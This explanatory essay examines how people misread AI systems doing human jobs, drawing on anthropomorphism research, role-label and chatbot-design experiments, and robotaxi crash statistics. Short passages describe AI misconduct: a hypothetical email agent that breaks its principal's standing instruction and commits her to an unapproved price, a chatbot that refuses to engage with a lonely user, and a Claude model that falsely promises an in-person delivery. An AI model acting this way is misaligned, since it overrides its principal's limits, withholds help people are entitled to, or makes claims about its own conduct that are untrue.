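# When people expect human behaviour from AI systems in human roles

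## What does it mean to misread a machine that does a person's job?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many jobs that until recently only people did, such as driving taxis, answering customers, giving advice and carrying out tasks in software. The people around them have a lifetime of practice at predicting human drivers, advisers and assistants, but hardly any at predicting these machines. They may well treat the machine as they would a person in the same job. Often that works, but sometimes the machine does something no person in the job would do, and someone is worse off as a result.

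In late August, Metzger (2026) reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that a car had run into the back of a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. Waymo said its vehicle was yielding to a pedestrian. The human driver received a citation for following too closely. Drivers constantly guess what the car ahead will do next, based on years of following cars driven by people.

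People can also misread a machine in conversation. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical person who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises and changes the subject, saying that it cannot discuss the person's private life and recommending that they look for support elsewhere, which would be cruel coming from a friend.

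A manager might tell the AI agent that handles her email never to email a client until she has seen the draft. She might then stop thinking about it, as she would with a human assistant who had agreed.

Driver, confidant and assistant are *human-shaped roles*, meaning positions that a person normally fills and that carry expectations about how the holder behaves. To *misread* a machine is to predict or interpret its behaviour as if it were a person in the same role, when it behaves differently from one. A driver who assumes a person is driving the robotaxi ahead, but correctly predicts what it does, has therefore not misread it.

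These expectations are of two kinds. A *predictive expectation* is a belief about what the other party will do. A *normative expectation* is a belief about what the other party owes, such as confidentiality, sincerity or obedience to a standing instruction. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) uses the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust, which shows the difference. In this account, trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet that commitment. People also rely on shelves, but without believing that a shelf has made a commitment.

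What a person owes others depends on their position and the activity. According to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, a professional footballer who keeps quiet about a wrongly awarded penalty breaks no trust, because the referees are responsible for upholding the rules. In a park game among friends, with no referee, the players depend on one another to do so. Similarly, Earp and colleagues point out that the chatbot's reply to the lonely user would look like a fault in an app that screens for mental illness but a sensible limit in a maths tutor. But nobody has specified the social role of AI systems well enough to settle which norms apply to them, according to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues.

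### The machines

An *automated vehicle* is a car that needs no human driver within set conditions, such as inside one city (engineers call this Level 4, on the standards body SAE International's scale). Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to the regulator's figures reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Unlike the passengers, the other people on the road did not choose to deal with a machine.

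A *large language model* is a program trained on vast amounts of human writing to predict how a text continues. The chatbots discussed here use such a model to hold a conversation in real time. People gave talking software job titles early on. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* lists Siri and Alexa as administrative assistants, Xiaoice as a "friend" and Woebot as a "psychotherapist". The study behind that article, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), started from the hypothesis that such a label changes how people judge an interaction even when the interaction is identical.

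An *AI agent* takes actions through software or accounts, such as sending email or changing files, while a plain chatbot only answers. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its *principal*. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest calling such systems "agentic tools", a term that allows for some real autonomy in operation without assuming that the systems have human-like intentions or can bear moral responsibility.

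### From the role to the loss

Misreading a machine can cause harm when people expect it to behave as a person in its role would, someone acts on that expectation, and the machine does something else. Suppose the manager expects her instruction to hold until she withdraws it, so she stops checking the outbox. A week later, the agent sends a client a price she would never have approved, and the client holds her to it.

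The sequence can stop harmlessly at any point. Some people never expect human behaviour, and talk to a chatbot as the product of a corporation they distrust. Others expect it but do not rely on it. A driver who keeps a good gap can be wrong about the robotaxi ahead and still have time to brake, and the manager could have set her mail program to hold every message for her approval. Very often the machine does what a person would have done. When it does not, the difference may do no harm. The user who tells a maths tutor his troubles may feel frustrated, or embarrassed at having said too much, but he can see why the tutor will not go on.

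Evidence about one end of the sequence therefore does not establish the rest. A survey may show that people expect human conduct from machines without showing whether they act on that expectation. A crash record shows the loss but can leave open what people expected. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to the US road safety regulator on a crash in Atlanta in September 2026. The robotaxi was standing at a red light in a left-turn lane when a car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. A human driver would have been standing there too, so the crash did not happen because the robotaxi behaved unlike a person. The Denver crash is less clear, because following too closely is dangerous behind any car and the citation does not record what the driver expected the robotaxi to do.

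### Social misattribution

The closest concept in the research literature is *social misattribution*, in which users assign a system a social role that its abilities do not support. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) defines it for any two parties to a conversation. One party misattributes a role to the other when the role requires abilities the other lacks, and the first party believes the other has them because of how the conversation went.

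People can misread other people in this way too. The paper's example is a well-liked entomology teacher whose school puts him in charge of a course on the history of music. He plays the clarinet and has read a few books over the summer. Because he sounds sure of himself and the students like him, they come to treat him as an expert. With a chatbot, the mistake can begin with a single good answer. A user says that the system "understood" a question about ants and termites, later says that it understood the question as an entomologist would, and eventually acts as though they were consulting an entomologist.

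The same three researchers had described a graver case a year earlier. In Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models*, a person with depression treats an application as a "digital psychiatrist", though its designers meant it only for therapeutic support. The user then expects deep expertise and a real willingness to help. The paper gives several reasons why this is a mistake. One, that language models can know little, is weaker now because the models have improved a great deal since 2024. Another, that an application does not answer to a professional code of conduct as a psychiatrist does, depends little on the model's ability.

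The concept of social misattribution covers only mistakes about abilities, which grow out of conversation. Misreading is a mistake about behaviour, and it can happen without any conversation, as on the road. People can misread even a very able machine. A chatbot could match a good psychiatrist's knowledge, for example, and still give its user none of the protection that a psychiatrist's duty of confidentiality provides. Ferrario and colleagues accept that a chatbot's technical abilities do support some roles, such as that of a concise assistant, and a user who assigns it one of those roles has made no mistake.

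### Error, overtrust and belief in a conscious machine

Misreading a machine is easy to confuse with plain machine error, but misreading causes a loss only if different expectations would have changed it. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who sat for 50 minutes behind two Waymos that did not move at a green light, until she called the police. She no doubt expected them to move, as she would expect of any driver, but the fault was in the driving, and once she was stuck, predicting it correctly would not have got her home sooner. Such faults are common enough that The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's cars as repeatedly meeting situations they have no script to handle.

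*Overtrust* means relying on a system more than its abilities warrant. Misreading can cause it, as with the digital psychiatrist, but people can also trust a system too much because it is a machine. Someone who believes that computers never get sums wrong may copy a chatbot's faulty total without checking it, even though they would have checked a colleague's. Misreading can also lead to too little trust, if a user sees a chatbot fail at something easy and concludes, as they might about a person, that it can't do anything hard.

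In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, which covers 22 ethical studies, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. They count the expectation of "role-appropriate conduct" as one form of *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. They list overreliance among the outcomes, along with emotional dependency and delay in seeking help.

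Believing that the machine is conscious is a separate matter. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish the capacity to plan and act from the capacity to feel, and Freire and colleagues stress that crediting a system with the first does not commit anyone to the second. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program, whose next move is often easier to predict by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by working through its code. A player can make predictions this way without thinking that the program has any feelings about its queen.

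A person can know that something is a machine and still expect it to behave like a person. The driver behind a robotaxi may see the empty seat and still expect the car to drive as a human would. As *LLMorphism* (2026) notes, researchers found well before today's chatbots that people apply social rules to computers they know to be artificial. A considered opinion about machine minds doesn't do much to prevent this either. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Freire and colleagues cite, 82% rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems are conscious, and about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. Any of the 82% might still assume that an AI agent will remember on Friday what they told it on Monday.

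### Where the human guess is a good one

It can still be reasonable to expect human behaviour from these systems. Engineers build them to do human work, and that work requires much of the same behaviour. To do a taxi driver's job, for example, a robotaxi has to stop at red lights and give way to pedestrians.

Another reason chatbots and agents resemble people is that developers train them on human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how this might work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model that learns to continue human documents has to learn to simulate the people and characters in them. Later training refines one such character, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. If this is right, thinking about the Assistant in human terms is a sensible way to predict its behaviour. The researchers recommend doing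 so, though they are unsure how complete their account is.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides some experimental support. Its stories contained characters with an odd habit, such as talking like a pirate after the person asking for help was rude. The AI assistant took on the habit more strongly when the more helpful character had it, the character an assistant most resembles.

AI systems in human roles don't fully resemble people, and some of the differences are hard to see from inside a conversation. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that was running a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. An obliging shopkeeper might well write such a message, but the model could not make the delivery. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gives more systematic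 evidence. It compared how models and people chose goals for themselves, and found that the models differed more from their closest human match than individual people differed from one another.

### Would the harm remain if the machine did its job well?

*Task competence* is how well a machine does its job, judged without regard to how others respond to it. If the harm from misreading a machine disappears as its competence rises, then misreading is a side effect of immature engineering, and better machines will fix it. Otherwise, better machines will not be enough. Long before there were language models, the design writer Don Norman discussed an earlier generation of software agents in his essay *How Might People Interact with Agents*, and expected the main difficulties to be "social, not technical".

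The Denver crash is only weak evidence for Norman's view without a comparison between robotaxis and human drivers in the same situation. The car yielded to a pedestrian, as a good driver does, but people also run into the backs of careful human drivers.

It is hard to say where the job of the manager's agent ends. If following instructions is part of the job, the agent that wrote to the client did its job badly, and the loss is a machine error like the two Waymos at the green light. The idea of misreading is most useful where nobody spelled out the duty. The manager's rule covered email but didn't mention text messages, because no human assistant would have needed telling. An agent could follow her rule exactly, write an excellent text message and still lose her the client.

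## Why do people expect machines to behave like humans?

The manager expected an assistant's tact from a piece of software without ever deciding to, as people have since the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built that program in the mid-1960s and named it ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, who learns to speak with an upper-class accent in *Pygmalion*.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a simple program that searched each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. It could answer "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you" after matching only the words "you" and "me". If it found no keyword, it gave an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

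The best-known version of ELIZA played a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose the role because a psychiatrist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing. In his example, a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats". The patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same allowance for the program, and credited it with knowledge and insight that they were supplying themselves. But if the excuses they had to make for its replies became too elaborate, they might decide that it was not so clever after all.

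Weizenbaum later wrote that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with ELIZA. *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes a passage from his 1976 book about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months. She began typing to it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that users still felt close to ELIZA even after he had explained how it worked.

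These are one man's recollections, and they don't include a count of how many users reacted this way. The secretary may also have just wanted privacy, as people do when they write in a diary, even though they don't think the diary understands them.

### Being polite to a computer

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues at Stanford began running experiments on such reactions. Their thesis, *computers are social actors*, was that people apply the same social rules to computers as to one another. For example, students are polite to their own teacher, and give kinder answers when she asks how the lesson went than when a stranger asks. The Stanford group wanted to know whether people would show the same politeness to a computer.

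*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the original 1994 experiment. A desktop computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, then gave them a 12-question test. It told every student that they had answered eight questions correctly, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "fair". One group did this on the computer that had taught them, and another on an identical computer in a different room. The researchers had made the computer as impersonal as they could, with no face or voice, and it never called itself "I".

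Students who stayed at the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who had changed computers. Ratings from the students who stayed also varied less. The researchers took this as a sign of white lies, because honest opinions tend to differ. But each group had only ten students, so two or three unusually kind ones could have raised the average a lot.

The Stanford group did not think the students believed the computer had feelings. The participants were experienced users, and people in these experiments denied being polite. Nass and Moon called the response *mindless*, meaning that people react to social cues with habits they learned with other people, before they consider what they are dealing with. Nass thought the cues included language, a voice, a face and a job that people normally do, such as teaching or answering telephones.

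Reeves and Nass offered an evolutionary explanation. Until very recently only living creatures, and mostly people, behaved socially, so the brain has no separate way of responding to a machine that does. As quoted by Heyselaar, they wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". If they were right, everyone should respond this way, and experience should not weaken the response.

In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. This time both groups gave the computer an average rating of 5.7, with equal spread. The difference between the groups was 0.03 standard deviations, opposite in direction to the 1994 difference. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and the 1994 difference was much larger.

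Heyselaar suggests that the original effect came from novelty. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote emails and documents, and had rarely used a computer that commented on anything. Studies of other machines fit this explanation only loosely. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Few people had a robot at home in 2021, so robots were probably still novel then.

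Another possibility is that the participants assumed the two computers were connected, so they gave polite ratings on both. This fits the scores, since both groups in 2022 rated the computer about as highly as the polite group had in 1994. The original result may also have been partly luck, because the groups were small.

Researchers disagree about whether this effect holds for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects it to, because chatbots are still new and give far stronger social cues than desktop computers. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a different view, that people who spend enough time with machines develop separate habits for dealing with them. There is some evidence that people already treat robots differently from humans. *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate towards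 robots, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

Politeness, though, is about how people think they should treat a machine, while misreading is about how they expect it to act. A driver may feel no need to be polite to a robotaxi and still expect it to pull away when the light turns green. Heyselaar's result is strong evidence against the claim that everybody automatically treats every computer as a person, but it doesn't show that people have stopped expecting machines to act like people.

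### When people see a mind in a machine

A theory of automatic responses also has trouble explaining why the same person will drive a car without a thought one day and plead with it to start the next. To explain this variation, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in *On seeing human* (2007) that three things determine how much people anthropomorphise.

The first reason is that people know a great deal about being human, so that knowledge comes to mind easily when they meet something unfamiliar, and they use it unless they have something better. The second is the need to understand and predict what happens around them, which psychologists call *effectance motivation*. The third is the wish for company.

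Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes several studies that tested the theory. Lonelier people were more likely to attribute human traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away from its owner. When researchers used films and other cues to make people feel lonely, those people saw animals as more sympathetic and considerate. In another study, people attributed more human traits to products that behaved unpredictably. Brain scans from that study showed activity in the areas people use to think about other people's minds.

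All three influences could affect people who deal with AI systems. The manager knows what assistants are like, the driver behind a robotaxi needs to know what it will do next, and the lonely person talking to a chatbot wants company. If the finding about unpredictable products also applies to robotaxis and AI agents, people have more reason to think of a machine as a person when it does something odd, which is also when doing so may mislead them.

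The theory also fits Heyselaar's result better than the Stanford group's account does. If people think of computers in human terms partly because they know little about them, they should do it less as they learn more.

### Predicting a machine by its aims

Dennett gave the example of a chess player who predicts a program's moves by considering what it "wants", and he called this method the *intentional stance*. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes it alongside Dennett's two other ways of explaining complex behaviour. The *physical stance* explains behaviour by its physical causes, and the *design stance* explains it by what the system is for.

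A driver behind a robotaxi may need to predict whether it will stop for a pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb. An engineer taking the physical stance could trace the signals from the sensors through the car's computers to the brakes. Someone taking the design stance could reason that the manufacturer built the car to yield to pedestrians, so it will yield. Someone taking the intentional stance would reason that the car has seen the pedestrian and wants to avoid hitting her, so it will stop. The driver has no time to trace the signals and may know little about the design, but can apply the intentional stance in a moment.

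To use Dennett's intentional stance, an observer works out what a system should believe, given what it can detect, and what it should want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever makes sense in light of those beliefs and wants. Dennett thinks treating something this way is justified because the predictions come out right.

People can use this method without assuming that a machine wants what a human would. Someone playing a chess program assumes that it wants to win, but not that it wants to finish early. People misread a machine when they also assume it has the rest of a person's aims and knowledge. For example, a driver might assume that an empty robotaxi is in a hurry, or a manager might assume that her AI agent has heard office gossip about a difficult client. In such cases, people may be able to keep using the method if they correct the aims and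 knowledge they attribute to the machine.

### What a job title does

ELIZA combined a human role with human-like conversation, so its users' reactions can't show which of the two mattered more. Phillips and de Visser (2026) complain in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* that research on robots often confuses a machine's human-like design with the human qualities that observers attribute to it. A role is different from both, because someone can change a machine's job title without altering the machine.

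In the first experiment in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, 140 participants planned a trip from Montreal with what they believed was a travel chatbot. The researchers told some of them that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and others that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager". A control group received no description. Customer-support workers wrote all the replies without knowing which description the participant had read.

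The description changed how usable people expected the bot to be. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 3.10 when the bot was likened to a professional or an executive and 2.41 when it was likened to a toddler or a teenager. The competence implied by the label accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. The control group, who had heard nothing about the bot, gave it an average of 2.99, nearly as high as the professional and executive groups did.

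After the conversation, the ratings reversed. Participants gave the bot 4.02 for usability when it was labelled a toddler or a teenager, and 3.58 when it was labelled a professional or an executive, though the service was the same. They were also more willing to keep using the bot when it had one of the less competent labels (4.25 against 3.42, with the label again accounting for about 12% of the variation).

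The researchers attribute this to contrast, meaning that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. But the professional and the executive also did better than expected, with scores rising from 3.10 to 3.58. The toddler surprised participants more pleasantly, but the other two did not disappoint them. In a second experiment with 120 people, willingness to adopt the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the trained professional, and no label in between had a clear advantage over another.

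Companies are unlikely to advertise a travel bot as a toddler, because people are more interested in trying a bot that sounds competent. In a third experiment, eighty people read a description of the bot without using it. Their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the competent labels and 1.5 for the others, and competence accounted for about a third of the variation. Developers who want customers therefore have a reason to describe a bot as a professional, even if this makes people harder to please later.

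The experiments show that a role can create an expectation, but they have two weaknesses as evidence about misreading. All the labels described people, so the experiments compared human roles with each other and not with a machine's role. A person also wrote the bot's replies, so the bot never did anything a person would not do, and participants had no chance to discover that they were wrong to expect human behaviour from a machine.

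Chen and colleagues compared a human role with non-human ones. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or a short video that presented language models as companions, tools or machines. The participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

People who had watched the companion video rated language models' capacities at 2.76 on average, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for capacities the researchers called emotional (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones. Their emotional ratings were still near the bottom of the scale. The companion video also described language models as having agency and intentions, so it changed more than the role they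 were given. But the difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned.

A video presenting language models as companions did not make people trust them more. Participants who saw it rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for those who saw models presented as tools.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos affected what people did. A new group of 604 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong and some contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with little difference between the videos (77% after the companion video, 75% after the machine video and 74% after the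 tool video).

The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched it accepted 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% for the whole sample. The reminder that Theta is a machine may have made them slightly more likely to notice that something was wrong.

A trivia question is a poor test of what people expect from a companion, though. Someone might tell a companion things they would not tell a tool, yet not particularly trust it to know Jamaican diving regulations. The study also measured what people thought language models could do, which differs from what they thought a model would do.

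Some evidence suggests that such beliefs weaken with experience. Across the ten capacities that both studies covered, cognitive ratings fell from 5.58 in 2024 to 5.22 in 2025, although the models had improved. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who used Theta before giving their ratings also rated language models lower on cognitive ability than those who had not yet used it.

### What a human-like manner does

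Designers can also keep a machine's role the same and change how it presents itself, which in a chatbot is largely a matter of wording. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, found 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in ChatGPT's replies, including apologies, encouragement and phrases such as "I completely understand". They count even a refusal that begins "As an AI language model, I cannot", because it sounds like someone setting limits on what they will do.

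An experiment in a driving simulator supports the common view that human-like features make people trust machines more. Waytz, Heafner and Epley had some people drive the simulated car themselves, some ride in a silent self-driving car, and others ride in a self-driving car named Iris that had a soothing female voice. According to Chicago Booth, Iris's passengers rated the car as more intelligent and trustworthy than the other groups did, and stayed calmer when the researchers staged an accident. But the voice also announced what was happening, for instance that a car had turned into their lane and that Iris was going to slow down, so passengers may have trusted it partly because they were better informed.

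Later work with chatbots is less favourable to that view. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language. They told participants it was a chatbot and instructed it not to pretend to be human. About 68% still rated it as somewhat or completely human-like.

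The researchers also asked people to explain in their own words why the chatbot had or had not seemed human. Participants mostly talked about how the conversation went: 32% mentioned its flow, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, yet 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it in a questionnaire. Asking people directly about machine minds may therefore draw out beliefs they would not otherwise have thought about.

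In the second experiment, the team varied the chatbot's manner for 2,400 people in six countries. One change, to its presentation, gave it a human name, emoji, informal language and pauses like those of a person typing. The other, to its social behaviour, made it show warmth and ask friendly follow-up questions, for example. People rated the version with both changes 0.39 points higher for human-likeness, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). Each change on its own added about 0.2 points. The changes did not make the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

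These effects were modest and varied by country. The fully human-like version seemed clearly more human to people in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not to people in Egypt, India or Japan. Trust showed no general increase in either a questionnaire or a game with real money at stake. Design choices that raised trust in some populations could lower it in others.

Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, found that people are sometimes less likely to follow an AI system that seems human-like. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four of her experiments but doesn't give sample sizes or effect sizes. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and could then change their own. The more human-like they found the agent, the less often they changed their answer to match it. In the second, participants made moral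 judgements, such as what to do after a restaurant has undercharged them. They preferred the human-like agent but took more notice of the robotic one.

Scott-Sharoni attributes this to *automation bias*, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. An agent that sounds human may seem less objective, since people know that other people have opinions and make mistakes.

Her third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Participants who played against the human-like agent became less cooperative as the game went on, while those who played against the robotic one cooperated at a steady rate. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate if a human-like agent failed to cooperate. If that explains the result, the agent's human-like manner led people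 to feel that it owed them cooperation, and to resent it when it didn't cooperate. In the fourth experiment, a simulation of a self-driving car, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

### Human-likeness, trust and harm

Human-like design tends to make people see a machine as more human, but only sometimes makes them trust it more. Iris's passengers did trust it more, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no such pattern across countries, and Scott-Sharoni's participants were more willing to follow the agent that seemed less human. People often worry that human-like AI makes users trust it too much and that they come to harm as a result. These findings make it doubtful, as a general rule, that human-like AI increases trust in the first place.

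The worry could still be justified for some people and some uses. None of the chatbot experiments lasted long enough to show how months of conversation with a companion chatbot affect a lonely person's wellbeing, and a trust game played after one short chat is weak evidence of that. A small group of users can also become very attached without much effect on the average results. But a developer can't assume that making a chatbot sound more robotic will make its users more careful. Judging by the Georgia Tech experiments, it may make them more likely to follow the chatbot's advice, which is a problem if the advice is bad.

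People can also come to harm without trusting a machine. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, participants who had heard nothing about the bot expected nearly as much of it as of a professional. People form such expectations from the work a machine does, before it has said anything friendly. A driver behind a robotaxi hears no friendly voice and may not trust the car at all, but still has to guess when it will brake.

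## Are self-driving cars hit from behind more often than cars driven by people?

If drivers expect a self-driving car to move like one driven by a person, and it doesn't, some of them will probably hit it from behind. Crash records can show whether such crashes are unusually common. The useful figure is the number of *struck-from-behind crashes* per million miles driven, meaning rear-end collisions in which the car under study is in front.

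Test cars that companies ran in California up to 2020 were hit from behind several times as often as cars driven by people. Since then, Waymo's driverless taxis seem to have been hit at about the human rate or somewhat below it.

### The Californian test cars

Since 2014, California has required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report every collision, however slight, and the number of miles the cars drive themselves. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) reviewed 256 of these crash reports from October 2014 to March 2020, when the pandemic stopped testing. The cars generally had a safety driver on board who could take over. While the cars were driving themselves, other vehicles hit them from behind 122 times, which was 73% of their crashes in that mode.

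That is 17.2 struck-from-behind crashes per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.2 to 20.7. For human drivers, Goodall used a *naturalistic* study, which recorded the ordinary driving of more than 3,500 volunteers with cameras and sensors in their cars between 2012 and 2014. The equipment picked up small bumps that nobody would have reported, so the crashes were comparable with California's. Adjusted for the large number of very young and very old volunteers, the human rate was 3.6 per million miles (3.0 to 4.3).

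In 18 of the 122 crashes, the safety driver had taken over just before the impact. Leaving those out lowers the test cars' rate to 14.5, still about four times the rate for human drivers.

Some of the gap comes from where the cars drove. Companies tested mostly on busy streets, while the volunteers drove everywhere. The volunteers were struck from behind 7.6 times per million miles in business and industrial areas, 6.6 times in dense urban areas (based on only about five crashes), and 0.6 times on moderately built-up residential streets.

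Waymo did most of its Californian testing along commercial roads in suburban Mountain View, and its rate was 10.4 (7.5 to 14.0). This range overlaps the volunteers' range for business areas (6.1 to 9.4), so the difference could be due to chance. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, tested mostly in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6. Goodall could not rule out that the streets alone explain Cruise's rate, because downtown San Francisco may be far denser than the urban areas where the volunteers drove.

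Goodall also separated the crashes by whether the car in front was moving. The test cars were struck from behind 8.9 times per million miles while stopped and 8.4 times while moving, compared with 0.6 and 3.0 for the volunteers. On busy streets, the two groups' rates were not clearly different for moving cars, but the test cars' rate was still clearly higher for stopped cars. Even in business areas, the volunteers were struck while stopped only 1.8 times per million miles. Goodall took this to mean that if the test cars' behaviour contributed to the crashes, when and where they stopped was more likely to be the problem than how hard they braked. A following driver who expects the car ahead to keep rolling may react late when it stops.

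### Fifty million miles with no driver

The Californian figures describe test cars that are at least six years out of date. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes of Waymo's driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In that period, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, not counting freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

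The researchers read the companies' description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept the crashes where the answer was yes or maybe and compared them with police records of crashes involving human drivers. The rear-end figures in the table cover crashes between two vehicles.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
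|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car hit it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| It hit the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

The two human rear-end rates are the same because every such crash has one car in front and one behind.

Teoh and colleagues report in their summary that Waymo's cars were struck from behind at a rate 40% lower than human-driven cars. This estimate is based on 13 crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the interval around the estimate is wide, from 65% fewer crashes to 3% more, so chance could explain the difference.

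The interval accounts only for chance, and the researchers acknowledge that deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. If they had included three more hits from behind, the ratio would have been 0.74. But they leaned towards including crashes, counting every "maybe".

Still, the interval rules out a gap close to the almost fivefold one that Goodall found. The evidence that Waymo's cars rarely hit the car in front is much stronger. They did so twice, where human drivers would have done so about 22 times, and even the upper end of the interval for Waymo's rate of these crashes is well below the human rate.

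### A high share and a low rate

The robotaxi was the car in front in 13 of Waymo's 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes (87%), compared with 50% for human-driven cars. These percentages alone don't show that something about robotaxis makes people run into them.

But the share is high because the robotaxis so rarely hit the car ahead. If they had done so as often as human drivers do, about 22 times instead of twice, they would have been the car in front in 13 of 35 crashes, or 37%. That is less than half the actual share, even though following drivers would have hit them just as often.

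The same thing happens across crashes of every type. Dividing the rate of struck-from-behind crashes by the rate of all crashes gives their share, which is about 20% for Waymo (0.26 / 1.28) and about 11% for human drivers (0.43 / 4.06). Waymo's share is nearly twice as large, even though its rate of these crashes is 40% lower, because its overall crash rate is lower by an even greater percentage.

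The 73% in the Californian records would have shown very little by itself, because a fleet of excellent cars and a fleet that kept stopping in odd places could both have produced it. The rate per mile was the evidence of a problem.

### Waymo's own figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars did not have significantly more crashes of any type than human drivers. They had significantly fewer injury crashes of six types, including crashes at intersections and crashes with pedestrians, but not of the rear-end type.

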